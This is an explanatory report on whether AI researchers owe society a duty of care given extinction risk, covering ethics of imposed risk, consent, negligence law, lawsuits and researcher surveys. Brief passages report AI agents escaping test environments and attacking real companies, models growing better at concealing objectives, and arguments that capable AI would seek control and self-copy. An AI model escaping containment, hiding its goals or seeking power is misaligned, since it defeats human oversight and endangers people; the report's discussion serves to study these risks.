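# The Moral Responsibility of AI Researchers to Weigh Extinction Risk Against the Pursuit of General Intelligence

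## The question and the terms needed to answer it

The moral responsibility of AI researchers concerns what people who develop artificial intelligence (AI) owe to everyone else when their work could contribute to human extinction. The question matters now because some of the people who train the most capable systems think extinction is a real possibility, yet continue to train them. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Hubinger was backing a colleague who had just resigned over the danger. Samuel Marks, who also leads a team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill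 all humans* (2026).

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had taken a similar position three years earlier. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists all three as signatories to a one-sentence statement that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Marks said the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). Many employees would like a way to escape these pressures. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) describes a July statement whose signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development, should that become necessary.

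Some critics think the warnings are marketing, meant to raise valuations and invite regulation that suits the largest companies. Axios reported this charge, but also reported that dozens of insiders had sounded more and more worried over months of conversations. Sincere worry doesn't show that the danger is real, but someone who believes a project has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone needs a moral justification for working on it, even if the belief later turns out to be false.

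### Terms

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, but definitions vary. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) describes general intelligence as the ability to use one core set of cognitive resources on a wide range of tasks, without specifying a level of skill. A 2016 survey of machine learning researchers used a much higher standard, under which unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, invoked the arrival of AGI in September 2026. Whether they were right depends partly on the definition.

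Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. Most of the worry about extinction concerns this later stage. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger called the risk from present models low but said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement is a cycle in which an AI system designs a better one, which then designs a better one again.

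Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's systems, wants a way to ensure that machines smarter than people still do things that are good for people, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. This requires more than alignment, because a system that helps a user poison someone does what the user intends but not what is good for people.

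Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out from a given cause, here advanced AI. Existential risk is broader and includes extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but never again control what happens to them. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if humanity recovered.

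Public estimates often blur these outcomes. Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, as Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 percent. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans, so the two estimates can't be compared directly.

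### The argument for the risk

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström sets out the case compactly. In outline, Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, makes these claims:

1. It is possible to build a machine vastly better than humans at the kinds of thinking that matter for taking over the world.
2. Developers could build one in the not-too-distant future.
3. Unless they take care to align it with human values, the machine may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.

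Häggström argues that such machines are possible by assuming that evolution is an imperfect process, unlikely to have reached the highest attainable intelligence. He also assumes that thinking is a form of information processing that silicon can do as well as brain tissue can.

The claim about goals rests on two ideas that are also central to Vold and Harris's reconstruction. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system's intelligence places no logical limit on what it aims at, so a brilliant machine could have a trivial or terrible goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Hinton makes the second point without using the term. He argues that more control helps with almost any goal, so a capable system that can set its own subgoals is likely to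 seek it. There is also some evidence from actual systems. Marks pointed to models from several developers that had recently hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies. These incidents are a long way from a takeover, but they show models taking drastic steps that nobody requested.

Timing is the most disputed of the three claims. Häggström calls it "much more open to reasonable debate" than the claim that such machines are possible. He wrote that in August 2025. A year later, talk that AGI has arrived makes long timelines harder to defend, though it leaves open how far AGI is from superintelligence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio once speculated that all intelligence might run into a "wall-of-complexity", where problems grow exponentially harder and extra ability helps little. He later signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The philosopher David Chalmers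 listed further obstacles to runaway self-improvement. Gains might shrink with each round, resources might run short, or designers might build systems with no motive to improve themselves. Vold and Harris reply that defenders of the argument have to show that such obstacles are unlikely, or at least might be absent.

That last fallback is weak, and it shows a limit of the whole argument. In their version, Vold and Harris conclude only that it is *possible* to build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence, and they decline to attach a probability. A reader can accept every premise and still think the chance is one in a million, so Hubinger's 10 percent needs separate evidence.

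Others doubt that the argument correctly identifies the source of the danger. The computer scientists Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, hold that AI could cause extinction without reaching human-level or fully general intelligence. If so, a researcher cannot dismiss the question by saying that AGI is far off. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, thinks that even well-aligned AGI would be dangerous, because general intelligence itself tends to create threats to whoever has it. As evidence, he notes that horseshoe crabs and their relatives have lasted more than 450 million years, while *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and already faces dangers of its own making. This compares a whole lineage with a single species, and it is unclear how far the comparison applies to engineered systems. If Klotz is right, though,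 solving alignment would not be enough to make building AGI acceptable.

### Whose responsibility

The term "AI researcher" covers people who differ in what they know and what they control. An academic who publishes a training method has almost no say over who uses it, and the important uses may come decades later, in systems the academic never imagined. Academic computing also gave people little practice in looking ahead. Critch and Krueger observed in 2020 that the field had no culture of publishing assessments of the harm its technologies might do.

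A capabilities researcher works on making AI more capable. Researchers at frontier companies, which train the most capable models, usually know what their work is for and may see systems that the public has not, so ignorance is a poor defence for them. But they don't decide what the company releases, and each is one contributor among many.

The question also applies to safety researchers, because some work intended to make AI less dangerous can also add to the risk. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Critch and Krueger warn that techniques which work on present systems but fail on stronger ones could create a false sense of security. They proposed 29 research directions for protecting humanity, and remarked that the document would have been very empty if they had included only those without possible bad side effects.

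Executives have the most control because they decide whether to train and release a model. Häggström addresses his essay mainly to them, and his example is Sam Altman's decision on whether OpenAI should release GPT-5. He considers whether executives might be unaware of the danger, but rejects the idea because they have talked about it so often in public.

The word "responsibility" has two senses that are easy to confuse. It can mean a duty to do something in the future, or blame for something already done. An academic who published a method in the 1980s with no inkling of danger may deserve no blame, but may still have a duty today to speak up about how companies use it. For most harms, the prospect of punishment or disgrace gives people a reason to be careful. After an extinction, nobody would be left to impose either, so AI researchers have to act on whatever morality requires of them beforehand.

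### Earlier warnings

The fear that machines might take control is much older than the technology. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote about it in 1863 and Alan Turing in 1951. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was among the first to ask what this fear meant for scientists.

Wiener's answers conflict. In 1947 a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a wartime paper relevant to guided missiles, and he refused in *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He wrote that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, giving out scientific information was "not a necessarily innocent act". He admitted that the company could get the paper anyway with enough effort, so the refusal was mostly a protest. By 1948 he sounded more resigned. In a passage that now appears in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*,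 he wrote that the founders of the new science could not choose to suppress it, because such developments "belong to the age" and would pass to others.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, came close to describing the modern alignment problem. Learning programs of the time could already beat their own programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener warned that if a machine acts faster than people can follow, they may not find out that they should have switched it off until it is too late. They therefore need to check, before they start it, that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what they want. He imagined a machine that learned to fight wars from a game with slightly wrong rules for victory, and then won by those rules at the cost of the nation's survival. He was less definite about the scientist's duty. He thought science moves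 too slowly compared with a single life for any individual to see far along its path, but that each must still try as hard as possible to imagine where new powers will lead.

In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed the more drastic step of "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and, with them, the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, so that one accident could spread without limit. His model for relinquishment was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, but he conceded that compliance would be harder to check in fields where most of the work is commercial, as it is in AI.

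Hinton's case is the closest to the present one, since he helped create the technology he came to fear. He had long expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, but by the time he left Google in May 2023 he thought it might take 20 or less. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) quotes him on machines much more intelligent than people: "How do we survive that?" He called Google a "proper steward" of AI and said he had left to speak freely, as Prakash reported in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (2023). He also said that he regretted his life's work, and consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." His regret and his excuse are about blame, while his decision to leave and warn people was about duty. He made that decision believing that a halt to AI development, though perhaps rational, was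 unlikely.

### A running example

Suppose that Dana is a capabilities researcher at a frontier company. Dana thinks that if the industry builds superintelligence now, the chance of human extinction is 10 percent. Dana also thinks that each year of delay would take half a percentage point off that figure, because safety research would have time to catch up. After *n* years of delay, for *n* up to 20, Dana's estimate is therefore

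extinction risk = 10% − (0.5% × *n*)

which gives 7.5 percent after five years, 5 percent after ten and zero after twenty. These are invented figures, for illustration only, and a real curve would hardly run in a straight line to zero.

Dana's 10 percent is also a different quantity from Hubinger's, although the numbers are close. Hubinger's covers the next decade, so it accounts for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence in that time. Dana's is the risk if somebody builds it now. The delay in the formula is for the whole industry, and Dana's resignation alone would not delay the industry by a year.

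What Dana should do depends on several questions. The first is whether Dana owes strangers a duty not to expose them to this kind of harm, because without that duty the size of the risk hardly matters. If the duty exists, Dana needs to know how far to trust the 10 percent and how much risk of this kind anyone may take. Dana then has to weigh the risk against the benefits of AGI and what people lose while they wait for it. Even if the risk outweighs the benefits, Dana might claim a right to continue, either because nobody may restrain scientific inquiry or because others would build the same thing anyway. Professional codes and the record of other sciences that have faced catastrophic risks provide a check on abstract reasoning. The answers help determine whether Dana should stay, object, refuse some of the work or leave, and how firmly the arguments support that choice.

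## Whether developers owe society a duty of care

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps not to expose others to foreseeable harm. Surgeons owe one to their patients, and drivers owe one to everyone on or near the road. Häggström argues from the example of a taxi driver carrying a passenger and two of the passenger's close relatives. The bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Almost any passenger would refuse.

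Häggström compares this driver with Sam Altman deciding whether OpenAI should release GPT-5 and finds three differences. The driver knows the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate for an AI model. The stakes are far larger in Altman's case, for good and for ill. And the driver at least asks. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger obligation to hold back than the driver has.

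The difference in stakes doesn't clearly support that conclusion, because the benefits grow along with the harm. A passenger with 40 years left to live who accepts a 1 percent chance of death to save five minutes gives up 146 days of expected life, about 42,000 times the time saved. The taxi case is easy because the trade is so bad. If an AI system cured several common diseases, the average person might gain more than the 146 days lost to the same risk. The taxi case better supports a more modest claim, that the driver owes the passengers care however good the reason for hurrying.

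### The argument

Applied to AI, the modest claim rests on these steps:

1. Someone who helps create a danger of grave harm owes reasonable care to the people in its way, at least when the harm is foreseeable, those people have not agreed to the risk, and they know too little to protect themselves.
2. Human extinction is a foreseeable result of building superintelligence.
3. Frontier developers help create that danger.
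4. The people in its way have not agreed to it.
5. Developers know much more about the danger than those people do.
6. Developers therefore owe everyone reasonable care.

The conclusion doesn't specify what reasonable care involves. A demolition crew has to clear the building before setting off the charges, but it doesn't have to give up demolition. Similarly, a researcher could accept every step of the argument and still believe that careful development satisfies the duty.

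The philosopher Heather Douglas defends something close to the first premise for scientists. In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), she argues that people can be responsible for unintended harm if they were reckless or negligent. They are reckless if they knowingly run a risk without a good enough reason, and negligent if they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Douglas sees no reason to exempt scientists from either standard. Some professions do have a partial exemption. A defence lawyer, for example, can leave it to the prosecutor, judge and jury to consider whether an acquittal is good for society. Scientists have no such system, and Douglas thinks they would dislike having one. Whoever considered the consequences for them would need the power to oversee research, so scientists would lose much of the freedom that the exemption was supposed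 to protect.

Douglas limits the duty to what colleagues in the same field could reasonably foresee. James Chadwick had no reason to expect an atomic bomb when he discovered the neutron in 1932, but a physicist working on chain reactions in 1939, after the discovery of fission, had good reason to expect one. The academic who published a training method in the 1980s resembles Chadwick. Dana, the capabilities researcher who puts the risk at 10 percent, can't claim ignorance, so any charge against Dana would be recklessness. Whether that charge is fair depends on whether Dana has a good enough reason to take the risk.

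The premise about causation is true of frontier companies as a group, though each employee contributes only a little. The excuse that others would build the same systems anyway needs separate treatment.

Developers do know more than the public about their AI systems, but too little to run tests like OpenAI's safely. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI later told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. If a state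 government with subpoena power can't find out what happened, the public can't either. But OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later.

Häggström concludes that developers should have to show that a model's risk is small before they release it. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI makes the same demand in *Taking control* (2025), arguing that companies in other high-risk industries already have to provide positive evidence of safety. AI companies' voluntary policies reverse this, because they let development continue until testers find evidence of dangerous abilities. If the harm is extinction, that evidence could come too late. But nobody yet knows how to prove a superintelligence safe, so for now this burden of proof would work as a ban, which goes much further than a duty of care.

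### What developers have admitted

Developers have often described the danger themselves. The heads of three frontier companies signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which explicitly mentions extinction, so its signatories can hardly claim later that extinction was unforeseeable. The statement doesn't give a probability or specify who should reduce the risk.

In October 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document that US companies file before they first sell shares to the public. The company wrote that people inside and outside it had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also conceded that its own safeguards were incomplete and that people had already got around some of them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include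 human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that the company expects its ability to measure their alignment "may decline" as a result.

It is hard to know how much weight to give these passages. Companies list risks in an S-1 partly so that investors can't sue them later for hiding something, which gives them a reason to include remote possibilities. By contrast, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic was playing down the danger to look like a normal company. On either reading, Anthropic admitted that informed people at the company take the possibility seriously. It didn't commit itself to a probability, but a harm can be foreseeable without one.

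In the filing, Anthropic had to describe the danger to potential investors, who are free not to buy its shares, but everyone else faces the same danger without that option.

In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofit groups use AI developers' own statements as evidence. They quote Sam Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", Elon Musk's talk of "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Some of these quotations are weak evidence of what the speakers believed. Altman's sounds like a joke, because he added that there would be great companies in the meantime. His remark is better evidence that the idea had occurred to him more than ten years ago.

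### Risk without injury

Suppose Dana's company builds superintelligence and nobody is injured. It isn't obvious that anybody has a complaint. Philosophers who write about risk, including Judith Jarvis Thomson in *Imposing Risks* (1986), use Russian roulette to test whether someone can be wronged without being injured. If a man points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a stranger and pulls the trigger, most people think he has wronged the stranger even if the chamber turns out to be empty. A natural explanation is that people have a right not to be put at risk by others.

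An absolute right against being put at risk would forbid driving, since every trip gives some pedestrian a small chance of dying. Thomson observed that nobody may kill a neighbour for a cup of coffee, yet anyone may light a gas stove to make one, although the stove might explode and kill the neighbour. Her wider theory of rights distinguishes infringing a right from violating it. An ambulance driver who crosses a stranger's lawn to reach a dying patient infringes the owner's right but does nothing wrong. In the same way, people might have a right against risk that drivers infringe for good enough reasons. This view preserves the right, but it implies that every driver infringes the rights of every pedestrian on the route, and it doesn't specify how good the reasons have to be.

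The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson accepts that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but thinks other considerations can override it. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this standard, because most people who face danger from cars also travel in them or receive goods that came by road, and drivers endanger each other.

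Frontier AI does badly on Hansson's test. A handful of companies expose everyone else to the risk, and nobody outside can expose them to a similar one. The total benefits could be very large, but Hansson requires an advantage for each person at risk. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries. Developers could try to meet the test by guaranteeing everyone a share of the gains, but they would still have to show that the share was worth the risk to each person.

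Johann Frick reaches a similar comparison from a different theory. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), he argues that a policy must be justifiable to each person, given what that person could expect from it beforehand. Suppose that a vaccine protects a million children from a deadly disease but will almost certainly kill one of them through a side effect, and nobody knows which one. Each child's prospects improve, so each has reason to accept the vaccine. Driving is permissible for the same reason if the roads make each person's life better on the whole.

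Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it is as large as the risk that it happens. The vaccine is nearly certain to kill somebody, but each child's chance of being the victim is one in a million. If superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, each person has a 10 percent chance of dying from it. Road traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year, by the World Health Organization's estimate, which gives an average person roughly a 1 percent chance of dying on the road over a lifetime. Dana's figure is ten times as high, for a single decision that most people have no part in. Frick's view doesn't forbid imposing this risk outright, but a developer would have to show that superintelligence offers each person benefits worth a one-in-ten chance of death.

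In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that no benefit justifies gambling with humanity's existence. He conceded that people constantly gamble a little with what belongs to others, since almost any action affects someone else, but he held that nobody may stake everything others have in order to make life better. Jonas allowed that a leader might risk a nation's existence in a war to save it from destruction, but not to make it richer. He made the ban absolute for humanity as a whole. He thought that an individual may perhaps choose to die, but that humanity has no right to choose its own end, and that we can't assume future people would agree to it.

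Jonas's view explains why extinction seems different in kind from a very large accident, but taken literally it would forbid nearly everything. Häggström points out that crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off events that end in global catastrophe. Jonas's ban therefore needs a lower limit, below which a chance doesn't count as a stake, and nobody would put 10 percent below that limit. To answer Jonas on his own terms, a developer would have to argue that AGI is like the war of survival, because humanity is likely to perish from something else without it. His view doesn't permit the gamble for the sake of cures or higher incomes.

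### Consent

Doctors usually make a serious risk acceptable by explaining it to the patient and asking for consent. Häggström finds it plausible at first that Altman likewise needs his informed consent before risking his life. But he argues that the medical model fails for projects that affect many people. If everyone affected had a veto, one person out of 8.2 billion could stop a project, and hardly any dam, airport or power station would exist. Without a veto, some people will face risks they refused. Häggström cites Hansson's view that it's wrong to speak of informed consent when an arrangement "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". He thinks the closest comparison to superhuman AI is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, because it too would affect almost everyone on Earth.

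Patients can consent to the risk of an operation because it falls mainly on them, but AI companies can't limit the risk of extinction to their customers. Someone who has never touched a computer is in the same danger as someone who uses ChatGPT every day. Using ChatGPT therefore doesn't count as agreeing to the risk, since closing an account wouldn't reduce it.

Häggström's alternative is collective consent. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and in August 2025 he wrote that we had none of this. The American midterm elections of November 2026 came somewhat closer. Democrats won back control of Congress, and they stress the need to regulate AI, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. But people vote for a party based on many issues, so the result doesn't show what they think about AI risk alone. Americans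 are also only about 4 percent of the people whose lives are at stake, so even a clear American mandate would not establish that everyone else consents.

Polls can isolate the question better than elections. Miotti cites YouGov polling from 2023 in which 82 percent of respondents wanted AI development to slow down and 74 percent wanted policy to prevent AI from reaching superhuman abilities. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, about 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was provably safe, or ever, and only about 5 percent favoured fast development with little regulation. Groups that campaign for limits on AI commissioned these polls, and answers to questions about unfamiliar technology change with the wording.

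Even a perfect poll couldn't establish public consent, since answering a pollster binds nobody and a majority can't simply consent to risking a minority's lives. But polls can undermine a developer's claim that the public tacitly accepts the risk, because large majorities keep saying no when asked. The 2025 answers also suggest that many people would agree if safety were proven first, which is close to the burden of proof that Häggström and Miotti want to put on developers.

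Some people, such as the terminally ill, have strong reasons to disagree with the majority. About 60 million people die every year, and some of them might have lived if AI had produced treatments sooner. At Dana's 10 percent risk, a healthy 25-year-old with 60 years ahead loses six years of expected life if the industry goes ahead now. Someone with one year left loses about five weeks and could gain decades. Regulators in many countries already let terminally ill patients try drugs that are too risky for others. A patient could fairly complain that the majority never asked for patients' consent to a delay.

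Dying patients' complaint that delaying AGI could deny them a cure deserves a hearing in any honest process of collective consent, and a simple majority vote would probably override it. But the complaint doesn't give them a right to decide for everyone. A patient who takes an experimental drug risks a life that is nearly over, whereas the same patient's vote for immediate superintelligence would also risk the life of a 25-year-old. Most people also think that endangering someone requires more justification than failing to rescue them. The strength of the patient's claim depends on how much AGI would improve medicine and how soon.

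### The duty in law

American courts already apply a duty of care, mainly in negligence law. A person who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty, breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and thereby caused actual damage.

The duty itself may be the easiest part to establish. In 1928 the judges of New York's highest court disagreed about how far a duty of care extends. Railway guards helping a man onto a moving train had knocked a package of fireworks out of his arms. The fireworks exploded and brought down some scales, which injured Helen Palsgraf further along the platform. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the railway owed care only to people it could have foreseen endangering, which did not include Palsgraf. Judge William Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes care to the world at large. The two views differ only when nobody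 could have foreseen danger to the injured person. Both imply that developers whose work risks extinction owe care to everyone, because everyone is foreseeably in danger.

For breach, many courts and legal scholars use a test that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Hand reasoned that a defendant is negligent if

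*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident without it, and *L* the size of the loss. To apply this to extinction, take a population of 8.2 billion and value each life at $1 million. That is deliberately low, as the US Department of Transportation has used a figure above $13 million. With a 1 percent risk,

*P* × *L* = 0.01 × 8.2 billion × $1 million = $82 trillion

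which is roughly two-thirds of what the world economy produces in a year. On these numbers, a developer who skipped a precaution that cost less than $82 trillion and would have removed the risk was negligent. Even a one-in-a-million risk gives $8.2 billion.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the burden should be compared with the *reduction* in expected loss. Dana estimates that a one-year delay across the industry would reduce the risk by half a percentage point. At $1 million a life, that reduction is worth $41 trillion. The burden of the delay includes everything people would lose by getting AGI a year later, so nobody can say whether the delay passes Hand's test without estimating that loss. The formula also treats a life as a sum of money that someone else may spend for a large enough gain, so it can't replace consent.

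Some activities are so dangerous that courts make people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. This rule is called strict liability, and the standard example is blasting with explosives. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, sets two main conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Anthropic's admission that its safeguards may fail is some evidence for the first condition. Whether the second is met depends on how a court describes the activity, because huge numbers of people use AI but only a few companies train frontier models.

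Negligence and strict liability can do little to deter extinction, because both make the defendant pay afterwards, when nobody would be left to sue or pay. Damages are also a weak deterrent to smaller catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it owns. A disaster that kills 100 million people would cost it no more in court than one that kills 1 million, if either would bankrupt it. Insurance normally spreads such losses, and insurers charge reckless customers more, but Anthropic told investors that any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

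In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution to the problem that no one could collect damages after human extinction. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, courts would add punitive damages in proportion to the catastrophe the developer had risked. The proposal works only if small accidents come before large ones and courts can tell which small accidents were near misses.

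Other plaintiffs want courts to act before harm occurs. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. They argue that the companies' practices are unfair competition and a public nuisance, meaning an interference with the community's health or comfort, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits count the development of AGI or superintelligence itself among the unlawful practices. The legal theory is new.

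California's unfair competition law also requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. Swenson reported that the four nonprofits therefore say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. That is a strange basis for a case about human extinction, but the legal system is built around losses to particular people.

In a more conventional case, Florida wants a court to find that OpenAI breached its duty of care to Florida consumers, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. In September 2026, the state also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, Claims Journal reported. The lawsuit may not have caused the pause, but the pause shows that a frontier company can stop training when it chooses to, which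 weakens any defence that restraint is impossible.

Some legislators want to settle the matter by statute. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would give AI companies an explicit duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Third parties matter most here because almost everyone who would die in an extinction has no contract with the company responsible. But nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, so the power to block unsafe models would do more to prevent one.

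The November lawsuit names companies but no individual researchers. Employers normally pay for the negligence of their staff, so Dana faces little legal risk. Dana's moral duty doesn't depend on who is legally liable, just as a lorry driver's duty to watch the road doesn't depend on who pays for the insurance.

### Too speculative, too remote, too widely shared

AI developers have treated parts of the case for extinction risk as real enough to test. Häggström recounts that before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it examined whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help. OpenAI reported that the model was "probably not yet capable" of this and that more research was necessary. Many researchers would still say that nobody has a duty to guard against a harm that exists only in theory, since no AI system has come close to killing everyone and the case for the danger is largely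 philosophical. But the tests suggest that developers could foresee at least part of the danger, because companies don't usually pay to test for dangers that no reasonable person would anticipate.

The incidents of 2026 are more concrete, though they are easy to overinterpret. California's attorney general calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", but blames a badly secured testing environment and poor oversight, and is dismissive of talk of rogue machines. This is good evidence that developers can foresee losing control of an AI system. Extinction would require several further steps, each of which lowers the probability. A low probability reduces how much care is reasonable, but it removes the duty only if a sensible person would ignore the risk. People who believe the risk is 10 percent can't say that about their own work.

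The objection about remoteness is that too much happens between a line of code and a catastrophe. Executives have to approve the model, customers have to use it, and the system has to do something its makers didn't intend. Courts sometimes excuse a defendant because someone else's later act broke the chain of causes, but they rarely do so when the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct dangerous. A zookeeper who leaves a tiger's cage open can't use the tiger's escape as a defence, and an AI system that escapes its developers' control is a similar case. The objection is much stronger for the academic of the 1980s, who didn't build such a system and had no idea that anyone would.

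Developers and their families would die with everyone else in an extinction. Unlike a factory owner who poisons a river but lives upstream, they therefore have a strong motive to be careful. But sharing the risk doesn't give them permission to impose it on others. Passengers could object to a taxi driver attempting a dangerous jump, even though the driver would die in the crash too.

Harming everyone may still be wrong even if no individual has a particular complaint. Public nuisance law is similar. A private person can usually sue only over an injury different in kind from what the rest of the public suffers, because otherwise a single blocked road could produce a million lawsuits. This limit doesn't excuse the person who blocked the road. The claim passes to public officials, who can sue on behalf of everyone, and California's attorney general is using that power against OpenAI.

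## How large the risk is and how much is too much

How much care developers owe depends partly on how likely extinction is, and estimates differ by a factor of about 200. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 to warn the public about AI, thinks there is about an 80 percent chance that it kills everyone. In 2022, 88 people with excellent forecasting records gave a median of 0.38 percent for human extinction from AI by 2100. To judge Dana, the capabilities researcher who puts the risk at 10 percent, we need to know how far to trust such estimates and how large a risk of extinction anyone may take.

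### What researchers say when asked

The best-known survey to ask AI researchers for probabilities took place in October 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform human workers at every task, and to divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", received a median of 5 percent and a mean of 9 percent, and 38 percent of respondents gave it at least 10 percent.

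Most respondents also answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

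Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet people who answered the narrower question gave slightly higher figures. The gap between 47 and 51 percent is small enough to be partly chance, and the medians look further apart mainly because people answer in round numbers. Still, the answers don't look like the results of a calculation. The wording also covers futures in which people survive without any power, so respondents' figures for extinction alone would presumably be lower.

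Grace's team ran the survey again in 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Alexander reports that more than half of the 1,580 researchers put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 percent or more. Most were academics with no company affiliation, so their worry is hard to dismiss as corporate marketing.

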